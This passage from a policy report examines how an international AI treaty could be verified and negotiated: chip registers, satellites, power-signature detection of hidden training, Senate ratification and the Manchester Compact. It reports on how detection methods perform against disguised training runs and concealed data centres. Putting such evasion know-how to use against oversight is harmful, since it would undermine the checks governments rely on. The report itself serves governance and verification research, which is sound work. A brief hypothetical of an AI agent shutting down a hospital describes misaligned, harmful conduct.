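| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 72 | 0.18 MW |

A single Nvidia rack, about the size of a large wardrobe, holds 72 Rubin chips. Negotiators would also have to specify how to count operations. Some developers train in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia lists more than four times the speed, so the larger run could need only about 1,700 chips and 4 megawatts.

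The choice of threshold largely determines which checks could work. Outsiders have a fair chance of spotting an 18-megawatt building but are unlikely to find a single rack. Verifying the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore depend on knowing where the chips went after they left the factory.

### Declarations and chip registers

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its large data centres, their owners and the chips in each. Inspectors would compare these declarations with manufacturers' sales records. A register would then track every new chip by serial number from the factory to installation, and later to resale or destruction.

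Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work well for new chips, because governments could watch the handful of factories that matter. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Chinese factories would have to be open to the same monitoring, so the register would depend on Chinese consent from the start.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to a company. Epoch had located the data centres for only 15% of the total, though it had looked just for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were equivalent to H100s, they would be enough for more than thirty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. They are probably scattered among many owners,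 but nobody can be sure.

Governments could also check roughly where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message goes out and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but not to identify which building it is in.

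In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. The checks cover where exported chips are, who is using them, and whether the use is prohibited. The proposals are meant for American export controls, but they note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Buyers accept an exporter's conditions to get the chips, but a treaty would require the United States to accept equivalent checks on its own chips.

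### Satellites and electricity records

Data centres give off a lot of heat, and satellites can photograph the equipment that removes it. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would look unusual.

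One estimate of what satellites can find is based on an experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. That is one small open study, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But small sites would still be hard to identify, because a 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

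The worked example's 40-megawatt site would be well above this limit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's power from the number and type of its chips where Epoch knows them, and otherwise sometimes from visible cooling equipment. So outsiders can already follow the construction of the leading laboratories' main sites without anyone's permission.

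Electricity records are less useful by themselves. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's accounts, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

These methods work best when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 29,000 chips in the worked example fall within that range. Satellites therefore make it risky, but not impossible, for a country to run a large secret project.

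### Inside the data centre

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and see where the cables go. Unless the chips are switched off, though, inspectors can't tell by looking what the chips are doing, because a rack that trains a model looks the same as one that runs a chatbot.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed solution to this problem. ("Chinchilla" was a DeepMind language model.) Built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show an inspector how those parameters were produced. Governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

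Inspectors could look for a forbidden run by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and used 29,000 of them in a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random, the chance that at least one was used in the run is 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the run used only 290 chips, inspectors would need to examine more than 10,000 for the same confidence. Lowering an agreement's threshold for forbidden runs by a factor of 100 therefore means examining about 100 times as many chips.

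Baker and colleagues think records kept on the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But the parties would have to trust the chip, and China would have reason to doubt a log produced by an American design, as would the United States with a Chinese one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that several mechanisms treaty proposals rely on, including on-chip metering, do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

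### Listening to the power supply

Instruments outside the chip avoid some of this distrust because inspectors can bring their own. Training leaves a pattern in the chips' power use because they process a batch of data, work out the errors and then update the model's parameters. A model that is only answering questions (inference) skips the last two steps.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip closely related to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, then trained software to classify them. The software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The software still detected at least 99% of cases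 with three of them. With the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as power and memory use, to detect hidden training. Their method was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but detection dropped to 43% in the hardest case of disguised training. The readings need no extra equipment, but they pass through software that the data centre's owner controls.

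In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that flags any departure from a recording of permitted work, rather than learning to recognize forbidden work. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method works only if the original recording is complete and honest. Otherwise the monitor may raise constant alarms or, worse, none at all, so inspectors would have to keep testing it with work they know to be training.

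These results are better than most people would have expected a few years ago, but they come from single chips, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A single false alarm in 8.8 hours is also too little data for a reliable rate. If that rate held for each of 29,000 separately monitored chips, there would be about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone, especially if an accusation could restart the race.

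A meter on the whole building would be simpler to install. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. It still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day against the best of eight disguises, which required roughly two to four times the computing power in small-scale tests. However, they simulated the data centre, so the method still needs testing in a real one. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

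### Does the declared run match the hardware?

A power meter may show that somebody is training a model, but not which one. If an agreement allows some training, inspectors have to check that the run taking place is the one that was declared.

A developer could commit to a record of a training run as it goes along, and inspectors could later choose short stretches at random and rerun them. This could work because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, a few steps from a known starting state, with known data, give nearly the same result each time. Repeating the whole run would be expensive, and two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters, even though both are valid.

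Liu and Sharma built a system of this kind in *Training Witnesses* (2026). They designed it to make machine learning papers more trustworthy, not to enforce treaties, but the problem is much the same. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training was up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger. A purely mathematical proof that a run followed the rules would be stronger, but *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as costly and difficult to use for routine large-scale training.

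Inspectors would also check that the declared work accounts for all the hardware, as an auditor compares sales with stock. In the worked example, 29,000 chips running at 40% for 100 days can perform 10²⁶ operations. If the developer's records add up to only 8 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the computing is unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as breakdowns or inefficient code. Baker and colleagues list the need for better estimates of how efficiently a given job should run as an unsolved problem.

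*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world. A device on every cable would compute a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work out the original data from it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and ask the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

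If one record in a thousand is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999^*k*, so 3,200 checks are enough for 96% confidence, however much data the site handles. The device would make it hard to get the result of a secret training run out of the building, though it would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

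### People who know

Staff can report things that no instrument records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They also suggest interviewing employees and drawing on the ordinary work of intelligence agencies. They are unsure how well any of these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

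A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will report it that year is about 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. But people in a closed military programme do not decide independently, since they face the same threats and often believe in the same cause. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989.

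Better protection for whistleblowers could improve these odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a draft treaty to accompany their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article X of the draft would have governments keep whistleblowers' identities secret, give them and their families asylum, and help them travel safely. An international agency could then demand a surprise inspection of the site they named. Asylum would mainly help people who could already leave the country, and employees of the most secret projects may find that difficult.

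### Why thresholds wear out

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Chips also become more energy efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Together these trends would cut the power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, each year. A model that takes 40 megawatts to train today would take just under 10 next year, about the least that open satellite studies can find. In three years it would take about half a megawatt.

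Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have many more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that as thresholds fall, searching for hidden sites will stop working first, while chip registers and on-site monitoring should keep working for longer. This is a strong reason to start a register early, because a country that has tracked its chips from the factory has much less need to search for them later.

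The erosion matters less if the goal is to slow the leading developers. The most capable models have tended to need more power over time, so an agreement could still work even if smaller groups eventually matched what the leaders can do today. It would do much less to stop a specific dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, from spreading.

Two other changes make the threshold harder to apply. If developers can spread training across many sites, governments will have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. Developers also use a growing share of their computing for inference, both when a model works through a hard problem and when it generates practice attempts for its further training. A cap on training operations would miss some of this computing, but extending the cap to all computing would restrict ordinary customers.

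Rules on software and research are harder to check than any of these. A better training method may start as one researcher's idea, which needs no factory and gives off no heat. *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It* would therefore place permanent auditors in selected organizations, including former AI research groups. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores such methods but acknowledges that people could misuse them. Hardware checks carry less of this risk because they concern machines in a few large buildings.

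### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspectors want to examine models, data and code, which are AI companies' most valuable secrets. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe unusually severe. A list of data centres would also help a government plan the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

Digital inspection can protect secrets better than a visit to a missile factory, because a computer can check a secret file and report only whether it passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a jointly verified data centre for this purpose. Each side would examine the building and its equipment before use. The developer would then send in encrypted records, the computers would rerun part of the training or test the model, and only the agreed answer would leave the building.

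Both sides would have to trust that facility, which shifts much of the difficulty to building it. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust by splitting the light in the optical cables, so that the developer can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring should cover only large-scale computing, and that if the monitoring equipment can also switch chips off, several parties should have to approve any action against a violator. These precautions seem adequate for commercial laboratories, but the US National Security Agency and its Chinese counterpart seem much less likely to accept them, at least at first.

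### What could governments check today?

Harack and colleagues say that many AI agreements could be verified today, but by their own ratings these are mostly agreements to share knowledge, share chips or work together on a joint project. They rate rules on what data centres may compute as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI in weapons even then. They reached the data-centre rating while assuming rapid progress in algorithms, efficient training across many sites and secretive military users, so it depends on the five years of effort but not on favourable conditions.

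| What to check | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Very large data centres, above about 10 megawatts | Possible now, if nobody hides them well |
| Reports from staff | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Location and users of exported chips | About a year, with cooperation from makers and buyers |
| Whether a chip is training a model | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
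| Whether a declared training run is genuine | Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| All large-scale computing in a country's data centres | Several years of research and construction |
| Small hidden clusters, and research done without large clusters | No reliable method |

Work on the methods in the middle rows has sped up. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot the company is building on a rack of H200s, which combines network monitoring with reruns of the recorded work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own optimistic claims. Baker and colleagues expect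 that determined states could get around the hardware methods until much more of this testing has been done.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not yet ask for a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm that every company is slowing at the same time. Chinese and American scholars are working together on the same question. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend joint research on verification methods that both countries would trust, and caution that existing methods vary in maturity.

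An inspectorate would also need staff. Uppsala University (2026) compares the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at frontier AI companies. It also notes that chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, while AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually.

Governments can write the first rules around the checks they already have. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were stuck on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and left out underground tests. An AI agreement on the same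 principle would start with very large data centres and a register of new chips. But leaving out whatever is hard to check can allow it to continue, as it did when both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

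## Who has to be at the table, and how could talks begin?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the 1963 test ban in ten days of talks in Moscow, then opened it to everyone else. Within months more than 100 other governments had signed. France and China refused, and both later tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both were still developing nuclear weapons, so the treaty would have restricted them more than it restricted the three countries that wrote it.

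Talks on AI could begin the same way, with the two leading powers. They could also begin among middle powers or at the United Nations.

| Start with | What it could agree | Whom it leaves out | What would stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Incident alerts, then matching limits on the largest training runs | The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and most people exposed to the risks | A quarrel over Taiwan or chip exports; the US Senate |
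| A coalition of middle powers | Shared safety tests, rules for public purchasing, conditions on exports | Both leaders in frontier AI | American or Chinese pressure on members one at a time |
| All UN members | Principles, scientific assessments, money and training for poorer countries | Taiwan, which is not a member, and often the United States by its own choice | The search for wording that 193 governments can accept |

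A middle power, such as Britain, Japan or Brazil, is roughly a state that has diplomatic or industrial weight but does not lead in frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the definition.

### Washington and Beijing first

The main argument for starting with only the United States and China is their combined share of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, among the AI supercomputers it could identify, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. A limit that both kept would cover most of the projects that worry people. Scher and colleagues also want few parties at the start so that the agreement can change quickly, and would later add other states with particular leverage over AI.

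Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, are pessimistic about this route. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States lacks an incentive, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and that verification is the obstacle for China, because Beijing will not let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods. Verification may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since several inspection methods now in development would give inspectors an answer without showing them the weights. Nobody has yet found a technical fix for the lack of American incentive.

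A bilateral start also presents other countries with a text that is already drafted, but they can still change it, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, countries without nuclear weapons pressed for and won regular reviews and a promise of disarmament talks, though that promise has proved much weaker than they hoped.

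### The landmine treaty

When a forum is blocked, governments can negotiate elsewhere. In May 1996 a conference of the CCW, the same consensus body that now hosts talks on autonomous weapons, tightened restrictions on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997.

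Only governments that supported a ban could take part fully. Austria wrote the first drafts, and a worldwide coalition of campaigners lobbied for them. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay, got neither, and did not join. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The treaty entered into force in March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

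Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013. Even some non-members changed their behaviour for a while, including the United States, which has hardly used these mines since 1991.

But Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Casualties passed 6,000 again in 2024, the year the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. The ban held up well without the major powers until some of its members expected to fight one of them.

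The landmine model suits autonomous weapons better than frontier AI. Dozens of armies can buy or build autonomous drones, so each one that gives them up reduces the danger a little, as each country did by destroying its mines. Almost none of the likely members of a frontier AI coalition could train a frontier model, so they would give up very little by banning such training among themselves, and the most dangerous projects would continue in California and Beijing.

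### What could middle powers withhold?

A middle-power coalition would need some way to influence countries outside it, and its best asset is the chip supply chain. European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply the lithography machines, optics, wafers and fast memory on which American AI depends, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Because a chip factory needs all of these, one determined supplier could slow production even if the others gave in. But because one supplier is enough, each government is also tempted to let another act and take the punishment.

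The leverage also works slowly. Withholding new machines would delay future factories but would not affect the millions of chips already in data centres. Refusing to service existing machines would have an effect sooner. Washington also has power over these suppliers, since its export rules cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

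Buyers can apply a gentler kind of pressure. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and they could refuse to buy AI from companies that reject independent testing. American companies have changed products before to keep European customers. But they have also withheld products from Europe, and a government may hesitate to risk losing a tool its hospitals and banks already use.

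Talent gives governments the least leverage, because researchers can emigrate. Britain's Parliament could directly regulate research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but Google could move its most sensitive projects abroad.

Dependence also runs the other way. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that warns partners in Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives". Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The letter was apparently aimed at China's new organization, WAICO, but its wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. It is not publicly known whether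 the department sent it.

These pressures help explain why most recent middle-power proposals are about access to AI rather than limits on it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning enough national control for a country to use AI in its own interest. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada work together to deploy AI faster, because neither has the scale alone. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductors instead of trying to catch up with American models. Brookings proposes a joint purchasing and industrial programme, and advises against using supply chains as a weapon.

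Some campaigners against superintelligence take nearly the opposite view. In late 2025 they proposed a coalition whose members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing outsiders' AI services until the superpowers agreed to verified limits. Critics reply that Washington could offer each member a separate deal to leave. Supporters would penalize members who defect, but they admit the plan depends on governments being deeply worried about superintelligence. Few middle powers seem worried enough to accept a trade war with the United States.

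A milder version would include the United States in the group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that chip-exporting states withhold advanced chips from any country that becomes an unregulated "compute haven". This is more practical, since the exporters would not be opposing one another, but it gives middle powers no leverage over Washington.

### The Manchester Compact

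Britain is trying to bring all the main governments together through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the plan to senior MPs on 30 November 2026. The "Manchester Compact" would rest on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
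- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham added some detail in the session, saying for example that independent experts might work inside the laboratories (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He called the principles the start of a conversation and denied that Britain had "a monopoly on the wisdom". The UK's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that AI's abilities could outrun human control. It is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

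The second and third guardrails could become real obligations, because a government can set a deadline for reporting an incident and check whether inspectors have access to a laboratory. The first is a goal that no developer can yet guarantee, and Burnham's text doesn't say what a company must do if it falls short. Requiring the company to stop training would turn the goal into a limit. The fourth requires someone to decide which actors are good, and many governments outside the rich democracies will suspect that they won't be the ones deciding.

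Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had published its own report on AI safety two weeks earlier, welcomed the principles but asked whether the laboratories would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene. Their view is encouraging, but it doesn't commit the laboratories to admitting inspectors.

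Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Burnham will therefore ask other countries to accept duties that British law does not yet impose on Google DeepMind.

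Britain's neutrality is also open to question. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham pitched the country as an "honest broker" in September. A day later, *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) described a UN speech in which he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, which Chinese officials will probably notice.

The G20 at least includes both leading powers, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. It cannot make binding law and normally works by consensus, so Trump could stop a compact or reduce it to generalities. The other members could work around an American objection, as they did at Hamburg in 2017, when they reaffirmed the Paris climate agreement in a declaration that recorded American dissent in a separate paragraph. A Manchester Compact on those terms might still commit China if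 Xi were willing to accept duties that Trump refused, though Xi has given no sign that he is.

### What poorer countries want in return

Starting talks at the UN gives the most weight to countries without frontier AI. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions for the Geneva Dialogue came from Asia and Africa. Governments there mainly want computing power, training for officials and engineers, and a share of the profits. Civil society coalitions that reported through the Global Network Initiative add that the 2.2 billion people who are still offline are largely missing from training data, so internet access alone will not give them AI that works in their languages or suits their circumstances. The coalitions want support for open models and for communities to collect and control their own data.

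Many of these governments also fear that limits would freeze the present inequality. India used to call the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid" for much the same reason. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have a similar effect, because it would cap new training but leave existing models above the cap in use. Nearly all of those models are American or Chinese, and the agreement would forbid a Nigerian or Indonesian laboratory from building one to match them.

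The objection makes a strong point about fairness but a weaker one about the likely results. Without limits, the gap will probably grow. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. A ceiling would at least stop the leaders from pulling further away. Whether a poorer country benefited would depend on what it could do with existing models.

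Leaders could share access by giving other countries chips or by running models for them remotely. Chips give a country more independence but create more sites for inspectors to watch. Remote access is easier to control and therefore easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Poorer countries would need the treaty itself to guarantee that a supplier could not cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

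The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for such a bargain. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its first limits and set up a fund to pay their costs. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how the terms of such a bargain can help keep a powerful country out. Its 1982 text would have made seabed mining companies share their technology with developing countries, which was one reason the United States refused to sign. Negotiators dropped that duty in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on the convention.

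Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that under the present mix of forums, rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, and the new UN bodies could prove ineffective. A funded programme of access would give some protection against ineffective UN bodies, because poorer governments would have something to lose if the UN process failed.

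### Votes, protocols and thresholds

Negotiators have to agree on how they will make decisions before they negotiate the substance, and that choice often decides the outcome. Consensus keeps powerful states in the talks but lets any of them block progress. Majority voting produces a text, but the outvoted states can ignore it. The Montreal Protocol has a useful compromise for tightening its limits. If consensus fails, the change can pass with two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. With only two or three states in the first group, though, each would come close to having a veto.

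Governments could first agree on institutions and reporting in a framework treaty, then add limits in later protocols, though they may never agree on the limits. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting the limits in advance, as modules that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a family of powerful greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree.

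Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan by itself, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that Covid-19 produced little lasting cooperation. They think a crisis is most likely to lead to good rules if its cause is clear, it hurts the major powers equally, and its field already has institutions and trusted experts. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the harm would be unequal and China would blame the United States. And if people had already lost control of a very capable system, even a well-drafted protocol might come too late.

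The entry-into-force rule determines who can hold up a finished treaty. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by all of 44 named states and still lacks nine of them. The 1997 Kyoto climate protocol needed 55 countries, including enough rich ones to account for 55% of rich countries' emissions. After the United States pulled out, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after winning European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization.

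An AI treaty could use shares of computing power in the same way. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States has 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. With a threshold of 80%, the treaty could take effect without China, and the US Senate would be very unlikely to accept that. Any threshold above 85% would require both powers, so either could block the treaty. One solution is to split it in two. Reporting and inspections could begin with a few members, while the limits would take effect only after both powers had joined.

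States that stay out can still wreck the agreement by hosting the projects it forbids. The landmine treaty relies on stigma to influence non-members, which would be too weak here. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with them. Chip exporters could do the same to small countries, but no trade penalty is likely to force the United States or China to join. Taiwan needs special treatment because its chip factories are essential but it cannot join a UN treaty. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and Beijing might tolerate a similar formula.

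### Getting an agreement past the Senate

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with one another, and each also has to satisfy people at home who can reject the result. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set", and an agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. Suppose limits on AI are scored from 0, for none, to 10, for a complete halt. Suppose also that Beijing would accept anything from 3 to 7, rejecting weaker deals because they would leave the American lead untouched. If a majority of senators would support limits up to 5, but two thirds would support them only up to 2, no treaty acceptable to Beijing could pass the Senate. A deal between 3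 and 5 would fail even if the president and most senators wanted it.

A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate will not pass anything stricter. But if it is too small, the president may sign a deal and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations, but the treaty fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

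Presidents can widen the range of treaties the Senate will approve by making concessions at home. Barack Obama won 71 votes for New START in 2010 after promising about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A president seeking votes for an AI treaty might offer money for American chip factories or for safety research.

A president can also avoid the two-thirds rule by seeking ordinary majorities in both houses, which is how Congress approved the first American–Soviet limits on offensive missiles in 1972. A purely executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can also abandon it without one. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. China would have good reason to ask for a more durable agreement before giving up anything it could not get back.

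Public opinion seems more favourable than the likely vote count in the Senate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But their answer might change if the question mentioned China. Opponents can already cite an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a $53 billion push towards superintelligence soon after a public call for a ban in October 2025.

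### Companies and unofficial talks

Companies hold most of the information that negotiators need, so governments can hardly leave them out. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before presenting his principles. Existing international bodies give companies different roles. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and all four vote. In the International Telecommunication Union, companies join the technical work but cannot vote on treaties. The second arrangement seems safer for AI, because giving companies a vote would let a handful of them help set the limits on their own main product.

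Scientists can explore ideas that officials are not yet free to discuss. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues credit exchanges like these with building agreement on matters such as red lines, despite national differences. The participants cannot commit their governments. But a prominent Chinese scientist is unlikely to sign a statement that Beijing strongly opposes, so the signatures are weak evidence of what China might tolerate.

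The Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists had met since 1957, show what such talks can contribute. In September 1962, when test ban negotiations had stalled over inspections, scientists from both sides proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and underground explosions without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to accept three of the stations that December, but he and Kennedy still could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year.
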